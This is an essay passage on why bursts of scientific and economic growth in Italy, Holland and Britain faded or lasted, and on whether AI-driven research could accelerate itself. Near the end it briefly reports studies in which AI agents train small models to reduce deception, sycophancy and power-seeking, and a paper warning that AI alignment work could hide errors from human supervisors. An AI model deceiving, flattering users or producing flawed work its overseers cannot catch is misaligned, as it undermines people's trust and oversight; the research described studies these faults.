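Some of the best Italian science came after Galileo's trial. In 1661 Marcello Malpighi saw the capillaries that join arteries to veins, and in 1668 Francesco Redi published experiments showing that maggots hatch from flies' eggs. In 1687 Giovanni Bonomo argued that tiny creatures he had seen through a microscope caused scabies (Mokyr, 2017). He was right, but doctors across Europe went on blaming an imbalance of bodily fluids until the nineteenth century. Most of this work was in medicine and biology, where the Church had less reason to object, so it fits the idea that censorship changed what Italians studied.

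A weaker economy could also have reduced the demand for scholars. Blasutto and de la Croix do not really test this, because income in their model affects only how many books people can buy, not whether a university stops hiring or a prince cuts a salary. The astronomer Gian Domenico Cassini left Bologna for Paris in 1669, when Louis XIV offered him much better pay, and no censor forced him out.

But Italy had about as many published scholars in 1680–1749 as in 1540–1609, so the number of posts probably did not collapse. Income per head in the north was also fairly stable after 1600. Italian patrons were becoming less able to compete with richer foreign ones, but this would have affected the most famous scientists more than the average professor. Poverty is therefore a weak explanation for the fall in the median, though it may help explain why Italy lost some of its leading scientists.

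### The Accademia del Cimento

In 1657 Grand Duke Ferdinando II of Tuscany and his brother Leopoldo de' Medici founded the Accademia del Cimento, or Academy of Experiment, in Florence. According to Museo Galileo's *The Accademia del Cimento*, it was the first European society devoted only to science, founded three years before the Royal Society in London. Its members tested Aristotle's claims by experiment. They measured heat and cold, tried to compress water, and studied magnets, sound and what happens in a vacuum.

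The academy had no formal membership and depended on Leopoldo. He took part in the research but also used the academy to entertain important guests and make contacts abroad. In 1667 he became a cardinal, and the academy broke up the same year. The Institute and Museum of History of Science's *Leopoldo de' Medici* attributes the breakup to the loss of his patronage and of his skill in settling the members' frequent quarrels. According to an old story, Rome demanded the academy's closure in return for Leopoldo's promotion, but there is no good evidence for this.

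Censorship limited what the academy published. Its only book, published in 1667, left out its work on Saturn. HistoryLab attributes the omission to fear of the Church, because the work had Copernican implications. The book contained only a small part of the academy's research, and most of the rest remains unpublished.

An earlier Roman academy, the Lincei, had also broken up in 1630 when its founder died. The Royal Society could survive the loss of any one supporter because it had a charter, elected its own members and charged them subscriptions. It was a corporation of the kind that Greif, Mokyr and Tabellini consider crucial to European science. Medieval Italy had many corporations, but the Medici never made their academy into one.

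### From Torricelli to Papin

Torricelli's work on air pressure had left Italy long before the academy closed. In 1643 he had a helper fill a glass tube with mercury and turn it upside down in a bowl of more mercury. The column dropped until it was about 76 centimetres high and left an apparently empty space above it. Torricelli concluded that the weight of the air on the bowl was holding the column up. Mercury is 13.6 times as dense as water, so the same weight of air should support

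0.76 m × 13.6 ≈ 10.3 m

of water. This explained why suction pumps could not raise water more than about ten metres. Torricelli set out his reasoning in 1644 in a letter to Ricci, the mathematician who later turned to Church law.

The news soon spread through letters and visitors. In Germany, Otto von Guericke, mayor of Magdeburg, built a pump that could remove air from a vessel. The Engines of Our Ingenuity describes his public demonstration of 1657, when he joined two metal hemispheres, each twenty inches across, and pumped out the air inside. With a perfect vacuum, the atmosphere would have pressed them together with a force of about two tonnes. Guericke also pumped air out from under a piston, so that the atmosphere pushed it down and lifted a heavy weight.

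Gaspar Schott, a German Jesuit, published an account of Guericke's pump in 1657, and Robert Boyle had his own built in England after hearing of the book. Denis Papin, a French Protestant, worked on air pumps with Christiaan Huygens in Paris and then with Boyle in London. Papin spent three years at an academy in Venice in the 1680s and later became a professor at Marburg in Germany.

In 1690 Papin published a method for making a vacuum with steam. He boiled a little water in a cylinder, and the steam raised a piston. When he took away the fire, the steam condensed and the atmosphere pushed the piston back down. HistoryWorld's *History of Steam* points out that the machine was extremely slow because one vessel served as both boiler and cylinder. Thomas Newcomen, who built the first widely used steam engine in England around 1712, may have read Papin's work.

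The historian Anton Howes doubts that engineers needed this science. In *Why wasn't the steam engine invented earlier?*, he describes a fountain that Salomon de Caus published in 1615. The Sun heated its copper vessels by day, forcing water out, and they sucked in more as they cooled at night. De Caus thought this happened because nature abhors a vacuum. Howes argues that someone could have developed a practical engine from such a device. That is possible, but de Caus's theory gave no way to calculate how much weight a piston could lift or how high a pump could raise water. Torricelli's work made such calculations possible, which widened what Mokyr calls the epistemic base.

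### How ideas escaped the censors

When Italian research on the vacuum slowed, people in Germany, France, the Netherlands and England were already continuing it, so Italy could lose its lead without Europe losing the knowledge. In China, by contrast, officials in the south could not build another clock after Su Song's left Kaifeng.

Europe's division into many states made this easier. A publisher in Strasbourg issued Galileo's banned *Dialogue* in Latin in 1635, and another in Leiden printed his last great book, on motion and the strength of materials, in 1638. Suppose each ruler has an 80% chance of suppressing an idea. A single empire would then tolerate it 20% of the time, but if ten rulers decided independently, the chance that at least one would tolerate it is

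1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

or 89%. Italy had several states too, and Montanari benefited from moving between them. But their decisions were not independent, because the Church put pressure on all of them. In 1633 Ferdinando II, who later helped found the Accademia del Cimento, let Galileo go to Rome for trial.

Mokyr argues that fragmentation helped because Europe's scholars remained a single community, which he calls the Republic of Letters. They wrote to one another across borders and judged one another's work, so a book banned in Rome could still make its author famous in London. In the slides for his Nobel lecture, *The Past and Future of Innovation* (2025), he adds that competition between states is a "knife-edge problem", since it also leads to war. Guericke had seen this himself when an imperial army destroyed Magdeburg in 1631 and killed most of its people.

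After the caliphs lost power, scholars in the Islamic world could move between rival courts and read one another's work in Arabic, but science's share of new books still fell. European scientists had similar advantages, but they also had printed books, and when the academy in Florence closed, London and Paris already had well-supported academies.

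## Why British growth continued when Dutch growth levelled off

The Dutch Republic had many of the advantages that helped European science survive the censors. Its printers published Galileo, its universities taught Newton's physics for a time, and its merchants had the largest fleet in Europe. Yet income per head in Holland, its richest province, had stopped rising by the early seventeenth century, while British income was still rising in the nineteenth. Comparing the two economies is therefore a way to test both the proposed causes of a stall and the supposed British advantages. If the Dutch had one of these advantages and still stalled, it was not enough to sustain growth.

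### Growth accounts for Holland and Britain

Broadberry and Zhai give these growth rates, in per cent a year:

| Economy and period | GDP per head | TFP |
|---|---|---|
| Holland, 1540s–1620s | +0.87 | +0.78 |
| Holland, 1620s–1660s | −0.86 | −0.95 |
| Holland, 1660s–1720s | +0.12 | +0.06 |
| Britain, 1450s–1640s | −0.03 | −0.19 |
| Britain, 1640s–1690s | +0.88 | +0.49 |
| Britain, 1690s–1830s | +0.34 | +0.31 |
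| Britain, 1830s–1860s | +1.11 | +0.36 |

The Dutch boom came from many improvements at once. Crews on a new type of fishing boat, the herring buss, gutted, salted and barrelled their catch at sea. Shipbuilders designed a tube-shaped cargo ship, the *fluitschip*, that held as much as possible for its length and breadth, the dimensions some ports used to set tolls. Windmills pumped water off the land. Farmers switched to meat and dairy while merchants imported grain from the Baltic.

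At the rates in the table, Dutch TFP rose by 86% in eighty years, but by the 1660s it was only 27% above its level in the 1540s. British TFP never grew as fast, but it grew by 0.31% a year for 140 years, a total of 54%. This accounts for almost all the growth in British income per head between the 1690s and the 1830s. More capital, schooling and working days also helped, but rapid population growth reduced the land per person, which cancelled most of that benefit.

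Broadberry and Zhai also report that Dutch TFP fell by 0.29% a year between the 1720s and the 1800s, but this estimate probably reflects an error. They put Holland's population growth at 0.68% a year, the same rate as in the 1620s–1660s, while other figures from the same reconstruction show the population shrinking by about 0.1% a year. With the population figure corrected, TFP stays almost flat over the period.

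Those other figures appear in Goldstone's critique, *Dating the Great Divergence* (2021), which calls Holland's golden age a classic efflorescence. He estimates that income per head rose by 56% between the 1540s and the 1590s, then did not grow meaningfully for two centuries. Services grew from 48% to 65% of output between the 1540s and the 1560s, a change that could happen only once.

Broadberry and Zhai attribute the later Dutch decline partly to British and French restrictions on Dutch trade, which began in the mid-seventeenth century. In 1670 the Dutch merchant fleet could carry more than twice as much as Britain's, but by 1780 it could carry less than half as much. The restrictions came too late to have started the slowdown, though they would have made a recovery harder.

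Goldstone also doubts that British growth was sustained before 1800. The British series shows farm output growing faster than population after 1750, which implies that by the 1800s England and Wales produced 84 pounds of meat per person a year. The average person in China ate about that much beef and pork in 2018. Other historians find that farm output per head fell by a quarter or more between 1750 and 1800, and poor recruits also became shorter on average. If farm output per head fell by a quarter, British income per head grew by only 0.20% a year in that half-century, rather than 0.39%. Nineteenth-century growth is not in doubt. *Britain, China, and the Irrelevance of Stage Theories* (McCloskey 2009) dates the break to 1820, give or take forty years.

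### Fewer and milder bad years

A country can become richer by growing faster in good years or by losing less in bad ones. Broadberry and Wallis (2025), in *Growing, Shrinking, and Long-Run Economic Performance*, find that north-western Europe pulled ahead mainly by losing less. In this invented example, both countries start with an income of 100:

| Year | Country A: change | Country A: income | Country B: change | Country B: income |
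|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5% | 105.0 | +3% | 103.0 |
| 2 | −5% | 99.8 | −2% | 100.9 |
| 3 | +5% | 104.7 | +3% | 104.0 |
| 4 | −5% | 99.5 | +3% | 107.1 |
| 5 | +5% | 104.5 | −2% | 104.9 |
| 6 | −5% | 99.3 | +3% | 108.1 |

Country A grows faster in good years but ends slightly poorer than it began. Country B ends 8% richer because its bad years are milder and less frequent.

Broadberry and Wallis express the average growth rate *g* as

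*g* = (1 − *s*)*u* + *sd*

where *s* is the share of years in which income per head shrinks, *u* is the average change in growing years and *d* is the average change in shrinking years, a negative number. For Britain in 1700–1750 and then 1750–1800, this gives

0.52 × 2.85 − 0.48 × 2.78 ≈ 0.15

0.54 × 2.47 − 0.46 × 1.98 ≈ 0.42

Overall growth sped up even though the economy grew less in good years, because it shrank much less in bad years. Over the longer period from 1348 to 1870, Italy had more runs of three or more years of growth than either Britain or the Netherlands, but also more runs of years of decline.

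The reasons for the milder bad years are less clear, but Broadberry and Wallis favour political stability as the underlying cause. The move into industry from farming, which suffers from bad weather, seems to explain little. When they recalculated medieval Britain's growth using the small farm sector of 1841, the rate rose only from 0.16% to 0.18% a year. They also doubt that technology was responsible, because steady technical progress should have improved the good years too.

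Their case against technology is weaker than it looks. Lower volatility alone would have weakened good years and improved bad years by about the same amount, but good years weakened by 0.38 percentage points and bad years improved by 0.80. These figures would result if lower volatility took about 0.6 points from good years and added about 0.6 to bad ones, while every year also improved by about 0.2 points. Technical progress could account for that 0.2-point improvement.

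Goldstone objects that economies commonly kept their earlier gains after an efflorescence. Income per head in central and northern Italy was the same in 1750 as in 1500, 40% above England's plateau between 1400 and 1650, and no further growth followed. Holland also kept much of its gains but still stalled. Avoiding setbacks therefore preserved earlier gains without producing further growth.

### The lasting gains after the Black Death

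The Black Death killed a third of Britain's people within three years, and the population fell by more than half within a century. The survivors had more land and capital each. Income per head rose by about 38% between the 1340s and the 1400s, and in the 1640s it was still about 25% higher than before the plague, as calculated from Broadberry and Zhai's growth rates. Holland also kept its gains. Italians lost most of theirs as the population recovered, and Egyptian wages were soon lower than before the plague. Spain did not gain even temporarily, because it already had plenty of land for its small population and the plague broke up the trading networks that had connected its people.

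Innovation may have helped Britain at first. Water-powered cloth mills spread in the countryside, beyond the reach of the town guilds, and England changed from an exporter of raw wool to an exporter of cloth. But total factor productivity fell between the 1400s and the 1640s. Britons kept their higher incomes partly through more schooling and partly by working more days, which rose by about 60% per person between the 1450s and the 1640s. The lasting gain from the plague gave Britain a higher starting point, but it is poor evidence that Britain was already unusually inventive.

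### Why British innovation did not fade

Mokyr (2002) argues in *Why Was the Industrial Revolution a European Phenomenon?* that population growth, vested interests and narrow knowledge all helped to end earlier bursts of growth. He thinks Britain was different because improvement sped up after 1820, as the epistemic base (the understanding of why techniques work) widened. He does not think the famous inventions of 1760–1800 were enough to set Britain apart. In 1819, for example, the Danish physicist Hans Oersted found that an electric current turns a compass needle. Other scientists investigated the effect, and inventors used it to build the telegraph. The physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then worked on both the science and the technology, so each helped to improve the other.

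Mokyr emphasises that this knowledge was European, with important contributions from France, Germany, Scandinavia and Italy. The knowledge can explain why nineteenth-century innovation continued, but not why Britain led.

Goldstone, in *Thoughts On The Industrial Revolution*, considers "useful knowledge" too vague an explanation. Chinese knowledge of seeds, crop rotation and ceramics also grew after 1700 without producing an industrial revolution. He points instead to "engine science", his term for a habit of experimenting with instruments and measuring power and efficiency that British natural philosophers, craftsmen and manufacturers shared. The engineer John Smeaton tested water wheels in this way, and mill owners replaced wheels pushed by water from below with more efficient ones filled from above or halfway up. Goldstone argues that water wheels improved more between 1730 and 1830 than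 in the previous seven centuries.

On the Continent, many scholars preferred to deduce the laws of motion from first principles, as René Descartes had when he wrongly concluded that a small moving body could never move a larger one at rest. Dutch universities were an exception and taught Newton's physics until the 1720s, but Dutch growth did not revive. This suggests that knowing the right physics was not enough without engineers who applied it.

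Goldstone's explanation fits the Dutch case better than Mokyr's, but it does not show why so many Britons took up these methods. In Cato Unbound's *How an Engineering Culture Launched Modernity* (2009), Goldstone adds that Britons had come to expect a better future, whereas most civilisations had placed their golden age in the past. The two accounts overlap, since Mokyr credits Smeaton with a systematic way of improving machines before anyone fully understood them. McCloskey emphasises workshops over laboratories, along with a new respect for the ordinary people who innovated in those workshops.

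Coal probably mattered more for sustaining growth than for starting it. Steam engines in Britain supplied 160,000 horsepower in 1830 and 9.7 million in 1907. Holland relied on peat and wind, which could not have supported growth on that scale. However, Song China's iron industry had coal and still stalled, while Switzerland and New England industrialised without coal of their own. High wages gave British manufacturers a reason to buy machines, but Dutch wages were high too.

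### Cardwell's law

The historian Donald Cardwell observed that no society has stayed highly inventive for more than a short period. Mokyr named this pattern Cardwell's law and explained it through politics. A new technique threatens people whose skills and money are tied to the old one, so they seek protection from guilds, monopolies or the state. Success makes the problem worse because a rich economy attracts tax collectors, invaders and others who want a share of its profits. Mokyr thinks such people ended much of the growth of northern Italy, southern Germany and the Low Countries.

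Like the Dutch Republic, Britain had monopolies and angry craftsmen, but the British government generally sided with the owners of new machines. When textile workers smashed knitting frames in 1811 and 1812, Parliament made the offence punishable by death. It is less clear that vested interests ended Dutch growth, because income per head may have stopped growing in the 1590s, long before the eighteenth-century decline that Mokyr partly attributes to them.

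Cardwell's law applies to single societies, so innovation can continue if another country takes the lead. British growth slowed from the 1870s, but by then other countries were industrialising too. Europe's many states made these changes of leadership possible but did not guarantee that each leader would become richer than the last. Goldstone compares Italy, Holland and Britain before 1800 to a merry-go-round, because each new leader reached roughly the same income as the one before.

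### Comparing the five societies

The table shows which proposed causes each society experienced. "Disputed" means historians disagree about whether the cause was present or whether it did much harm.

| Proposed cause | China | Islamic world | Italy | Dutch Republic | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow epistemic base | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, then widening |
| Cheap labour | Disputed before 1700 | Only later | Disputed | No | No |
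| Shortage of land or fuel | Yes, worst after 1700 | Disputed | Disputed | Yes, eased by imports | Land only |
| Elites or guilds blocking change | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Yes, but weaker |
| Official or religious limits on science | Disputed | Disputed | Yes, effect disputed | Few | Few |
| Science dependent on patrons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Less | Less |
| High taxes | Disputed | Yes, in Iraq | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
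| Conquest | Yes, after incomes fell | Yes, after incomes fell | In part | Only after growth stopped | No |
| Severe plague | Unclear | Yes, after incomes fell | Yes | Yes | Yes, milder after 1600 |
| Loss of major markets | Yes, for northern iron | Unclear | Yes | Yes, after 1650 | No |

High taxes and plague did not stop growth in Britain, so neither is enough to cause a stall. All five societies began their booms with limited knowledge of why their techniques worked, so this does not prevent a boom from starting. Cheap labour cannot explain the Dutch stall. Conquest and lost markets distinguish Britain most clearly from the other societies, but they often came after growth had already stopped. The most plausible explanation is that Britain had both enough security to avoid large setbacks and a growing ability to improve machines through experiment and science.

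### What five cases can prove

Even a perfect match in the table could be a coincidence. A cause would match perfectly if it were present in the four societies that stalled and absent from Britain. If a coin toss decided whether each society had a given cause, the chance of that pattern would be 1 in 32. With ten unrelated causes, the chance that at least one would match is

1 − (31/32)¹⁰ ≈ 0.27

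or 27%. With fifty causes, it is 80%, and historians have proposed a great many. Five cases also cannot show which combination of causes mattered, because there are far more possible combinations than societies.

The cases are also not independent. Italian astronomers learned from Arabic texts, the Dutch copied Italian goods, and Britain competed with both Italy and the Netherlands. The cases are famous because they had golden ages, so the comparison leaves out societies that had similar advantages but never boomed. Britain is included because historians know its growth continued.

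A small sample of societies is more useful for disproving general claims, such as that high taxes always cause a stall, than for showing what caused a particular stall. To identify the cause, historians need evidence from within each society, such as whether clothmakers near a new source of power adopted different machines from clothmakers elsewhere.

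## Whether AI discoveries make further discoveries easier

If British growth lasted because science and technology kept improving each other, an AI-driven research boom could last for the same reason. In such a boom, AI systems speed up discovery by doing a large share of the research, including research on AI. Researchers tend to find the easy things first, so the boom can continue only if each discovery makes later ones easier by enough to outweigh the greater difficulty of what remains.

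### Science and its instruments

In his Nobel lecture of December 2025, quoted at length on the economics blog Conversable Economist, Mokyr argued that most kinds of growth run into diminishing returns. Investment, trade and better institutions each bring large gains at first and smaller ones later. He argued that technology can escape this slowdown if science keeps advancing, and compared new science to a ladder that lets people reach fruit higher up the tree.

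Technology helps science in return, often through better instruments. Around 1830 Joseph Jackson Lister made microscope lenses with much less blur and false colour than earlier ones, so biologists could see bacteria clearly. Pasteur needed good microscopes for the work on microbes that explained why Appert's canning method worked. X-ray crystallography, which reveals the arrangement of atoms, led to more than 20 Nobel prizes, and lasers allowed physicists to detect gravitational waves. Mokyr describes a feedback loop between propositional and prescriptive knowledge that "possibly diverges", meaning that knowledge might grow without limit.

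One of his slides shows evidence on the other side, known as Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards). The number of new drugs per dollar of research roughly halved every nine years between 1950 and 2010, even though biologists had far better instruments by the end of that period.

Mokyr counts AI among scientific instruments. He calls it a "fabulous" research assistant and told Marketplace (2025) that it would make knowledge advance much faster. Unlike a microscope, though, AI systems can now do part of the scientist's own work. A microscope needs a scientist to look through it, so the number of scientists limits how much microscopes can add.

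### The condition for a boom that feeds itself

Economists often describe the production of ideas with the equation

d*A*/d*t* = *c* · *R*^λ · *A*^φ

*A* is the stock of useful ideas, *R* is research effort and *c* is a constant. The exponent λ measures how strongly the rate of discovery responds to extra effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as many discoveries. λ is lower if they duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ measures how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. Mokyr's ladders raise φ, and the loss of the easy discoveries lowers it.

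Suppose λ is 0.6 and φ is 0.5. With a fixed number of human researchers, the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A*^(φ − 1), so each tenfold gain in ideas cuts the growth rate by 68%. Past discoveries help, but not enough to keep growth going. Now suppose AI systems take over the research and their total effort grows in step with *A*. Putting *A* in place of *R* gives

growth rate of *A* = *c* · *A*^(λ + φ − 1)

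The two exponents now add up to 1.1, so each tenfold gain in *A* raises the growth rate by 26% (a factor of 10^0.1). If they added up to 0.9, each tenfold gain would lower the growth rate by 21%. Growth therefore speeds up when λ + φ is greater than 1 and slows down when it is less. The table shows how long successive tenfold gains take if *A* starts out growing at an illustrative 10% a year.

| Gain in *A* | λ + φ = 1.1 | λ + φ = 1.0 | λ + φ = 0.9 |
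|---|---|---|---|
| First tenfold | 21 years | 23 years | 26 years |
| Second tenfold | 16 years | 23 years | 33 years |
| Third tenfold | 13 years | 23 years | 41 years |

At 1.1, *A* becomes infinite after 100 years, so the equation no longer describes anything real by then. At 0.9, growth has slowed to 5% a year after a century, but *A* is about a thousand times larger than at the start. A boom that fails the condition could therefore still grow much bigger before it fades than any efflorescence did.

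The assumption that effort grows in step with ideas is strong, because AI research also needs compute, the processing capacity for training models and running experiments. If effort grew only half as fast as *A*, λ would contribute half as much to the sum in the example. The sum would then be 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, and growth would fade.

Estimates of the exponents vary widely by field. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues assumed λ is 1. Their results imply φ is about −2.1 for the American economy as a whole and about 0.8 for computer chips. λ + φ is therefore about −1.1 for the economy, which is far too low to meet the condition, and about 1.8 for chips, which meets it comfortably.

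For AI software, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought estimated the ratio λ/(1 − φ) in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). When φ is below 1, this ratio is greater than 1 exactly when λ + φ is. Their central estimate was 1.2, as in the example above, but their range was 0.4 to 3.6. On those figures, research on AI software could either accelerate or fade.

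The estimates also come from research that people did, and AI could change the exponents. A discovery raises *R* only if it makes AI systems better or cheaper researchers, and a new theorem may add to mathematics without doing either.

### AI proofs that people have not understood

Mathematics is the best field for studying what happens when people get results before they understand them, because a computer can confirm a proof that nobody has worked through. Lean, the most widely used program for this, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules.

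In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to AI companies' use of famous problems as a benchmark. In their declaration, which Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they accept that AI can solve major problems but regard solving them as a proxy for the real aim, conceptual understanding. When a mathematician solved a famous problem, the solution usually contained a new method, which others spent years simplifying until students could learn it from a textbook. The signatories fear that a rapid stream of true-or-false answers with unexplained methods could destroy the conditions that new ideas need.

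OpenAI released 372 results on 6 October. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that nobody seemed to have understood more than a few of the proofs yet. One proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that computers cannot efficiently find even good approximate answers to many optimisation problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years, could not read the paper without AI help. It used a strange new construction and cited earlier work without explaining why that work applied. She had to ask another OpenAI model to gather the claims she needed from different parts of the text.

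People caught up much faster with the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which concerns whether quantum computers can be exponentially faster at answering yes-or-no questions about random data. In 2009 Aaronson and Andris Ambainis showed that the answer is no if a certain statement about polynomials is true. The probability that a quantum algorithm answers yes after reading its input *T* times is a polynomial of degree at most 2*T* in the input bits. The conjecture was that if such a polynomial varies appreciably, at least one bit has a noticeable influence on it. If so, an ordinary computer can read that bit, work out the remaining polynomial and repeat until the other bits hardly matter. It needs more readings than the quantum computer, but not exponentially more.

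The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) found the proof by running a non-public Anthropic model in its own research system (PSI, *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*, 2026). Two days after the announcement, Aaronson reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it, though he had not yet done so himself. Four researchers at MIT and Stanford had already written an exposition of it. The proof was probably easier to understand because mathematicians had spent years proving special cases of the conjecture and knew what would follow from it.

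### OpenAI's results on matrix multiplication

The ordinary way to multiply two tables of numbers, each with *n* rows and *n* columns, takes about *n*³ operations. In 1969 Volker Strassen reduced the exponent to about 2.81, and by 2024 others had lowered it to about 2.371. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes how OpenAI reduced it to 9/4, or 2.25, in October 2026.

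Within weeks, other researchers who understood the AI result used it to make further discoveries. Rafael Pass found an independent proof that constructs the method explicitly. Alimzhan Amanov and two colleagues extended the result to every number system of the relevant kind and showed that this type of argument could not go below 9/4. By 27 October, Shpilka (2026) had published *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*.

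On 24 November OpenAI released a 111-page proof that no method can beat 9/4, with the exponent formalised in Lean. The proof shows that a faster method could be used to compress a certain kind of network repeatedly, until the network was smaller than another theorem allows. That theorem relies on other AI-written papers released the same day. OpenAI also replaced its October result on the Fourier transform, a basic operation in signal processing, with a much stronger one. AI systems were therefore extending AI results before most mathematicians had understood them. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) thinks that understanding the new solutions might take years.

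The paper on matrices also contained a discovery that OpenAI had missed. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* that two outside mathematicians noticed one step settled a separate question about how hard it is to tell whether all the items in a list are different. Earlier lower bounds for such problems grew only in proportion to the list's length, and the new one grows faster. Another AI system might have noticed this too, but only if someone had asked it to look.

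None of this makes computers faster in practice, as Maier points out, because the theorem describes how the number of operations grows for extremely large tables. The matrix results are good evidence that discoveries in mathematics can build on one another quickly, but poor evidence that those discoveries help AI research.

### Does the epistemic base have to be in human minds?

IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics* reports that Peter Scholze, one of the Fields medallists who signed the September declaration, sees human understanding as the goal of mathematical research. On that view, a proof that nobody understands is unfinished. But growth in knowledge requires only that someone or something can use each result to find the next one.

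Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, questions whether the change is as sharp as the medallists suggest. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he points to the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof runs to thousands of pages. No individual mathematician can fully absorb the proof, so groups already share the work of understanding it.

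An epistemic base that only AI systems can use could still guide further research. It might be more secure than older knowledge, because a Lean proof leaves little room for the kind of doubt that delayed the adoption of Semmelweis's advice on handwashing. It also seems less likely to be lost, as the knowledge behind Su Song's clock was, because anyone with a sufficiently capable model can ask it to explain a published proof.

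The main weakness of such a base is undetected error. OpenAI withdrew three papers in algebraic geometry in October after a sign error was found, and none had a Lean proof. Most sciences have nothing like Lean. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that undetected error is a danger in alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. Many of its questions have no clear test, so AI systems could produce convincing work with mistakes that neither they nor their human supervisors notice. Later research would then build on those mistakes, and the stock of ideas would appear to grow faster than it did.

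### AI systems as AI researchers

AI systems can already do useful research on AI when a clear test exists. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten faults in small open models. The faults included deception and sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs.

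Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. After reading a survey of earlier research, each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one processor and received a score from a separate program. The score combined several tests and fell to zero if the method failed to improve on even one of them. The agents shared their code and results so they could build on each other's work.

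The best methods reduced all ten faults and also worked on a test the agents had never seen. For comparison, 28 experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to propose ideas for seven of the faults. On average, the agents passed the best human idea after 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 noisy scores. Starting the agents from a human idea made no detectable difference.

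The experiment is also weak evidence about φ. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey of earlier research, the agents achieved 20.7% of the possible improvement on sycophancy, down from 29.4%. When they stopped the agents from reading one another's results, that share fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. Earlier discoveries evidently helped with later ones. But each comparison relies on a single run, and neither shows whether the help outweighs the growing difficulty of finding something new.

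Another test came closer to a loop in which each model improves the next. A weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, prepared training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The training improved Opus's behavior on ten measures, but that doesn't mean it made Opus a better researcher.

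### Choosing what to study

The agents had a score to raise, but a scientist usually has to decide which question is worth months of work before any score exists. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this judgement with 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. For each pair, a model had to pick the proposal that experienced researchers had preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

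The test is small, so each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and even 60% is hard to distinguish from guessing. It also measures agreement with expert researchers, who could be wrong and who agreed with one another only 53% of the time before discussing the proposals. The results still suggest that models' judgement about research is not improving as quickly as their ability to carry it out.

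*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 proposals, which six AI models wrote using only literature available in 2025, with papers from 2026. The models took up the same tasks and methods as human researchers but rarely the same concrete approaches. Experts who did not know which proposals came from AI rated the AI ones lower, especially on their chance of success. They gave the lowest ratings to proposals that resembled no human paper, so the unusual ideas were probably weak rather than opportunities that people had missed.

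### Whether AI narrows research

If AI systems share the same preferences, a large increase in research effort could go into a small number of approaches. The arithmetic resembles Lin's account of invention by trial and error. Suppose each approach to a problem has a 5% chance of working. If 100 agents try 100 different approaches, the chance that at least one works is over 99%. If they crowd into five approaches, it is

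1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23

or 23%. In the equation for ideas, this kind of duplication lowers λ.

Chen and colleagues saw agents crowd heavily into the same techniques. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods relied on one basic technique, and for power-seeking, 95% relied on another. In both cases the agents followed the dominant approach in the published literature. But they switched techniques on two other faults when an alternative scored better. Scores kept rising while the variety of methods declined slightly, so crowding did little visible harm over two days of work on a well-defined problem.

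Different AI models may favor the same research directions. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, asked models to choose the next step for a research project. The models often preferred different steps from the human authors, and several models shared some of these preferences. Using models from competing companies may therefore add less variety than using the same number of independent research groups. *IdeaTaste* is more reassuring about breadth, since large sets of AI proposals cited earlier work about as diversely as a human research community did.

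When human scientists use AI, the range of topics they study as a group seems to narrow slightly. Qianyue Hao and colleagues analysed about 41 million papers for *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026). Scientists who used AI published more and were cited more, but together they covered a range of topics almost 5% smaller. AI-assisted work tended to move towards subjects with plenty of data. However, scientists in data-rich fields may have been more likely to adopt AI, and most of the papers came out before AI systems could carry out research themselves.

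Crowding among AI agents may be easier to reduce than crowding among people, who have careers and reputations tied to their methods. In two further runs, Chen and colleagues let agents test a method only if another model judged it new enough. The winning methods became much more novel and scored at least as well on the tests the agents were optimizing for. In separate simulated conversations, the new method for power-seeking did much better than the usual one, but the new method for sycophancy did worse.

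## Chips, power and experiments as limits on AI research

AI agents can think of ideas faster than anyone can test them. A company can start thousands more copies of an AI researcher within minutes, but the copies and their experiments run on the same chips, and new data centres take years to build. With the supply of chips fixed in the short run, each extra copy eventually adds very little, as each extra farmer did on the limited land of the Yangzi Delta.

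### Chips and farmland

Each AI copy uses chips that could have run experiments, so as copies multiply, each has less compute to test its ideas. Unlike a farming family, which had to feed all its members, a company can shut down copies when their chips would be more useful for experiments. Kang Chao similarly objected to Elvin that a landlord would stop hiring workers while he still had a surplus.

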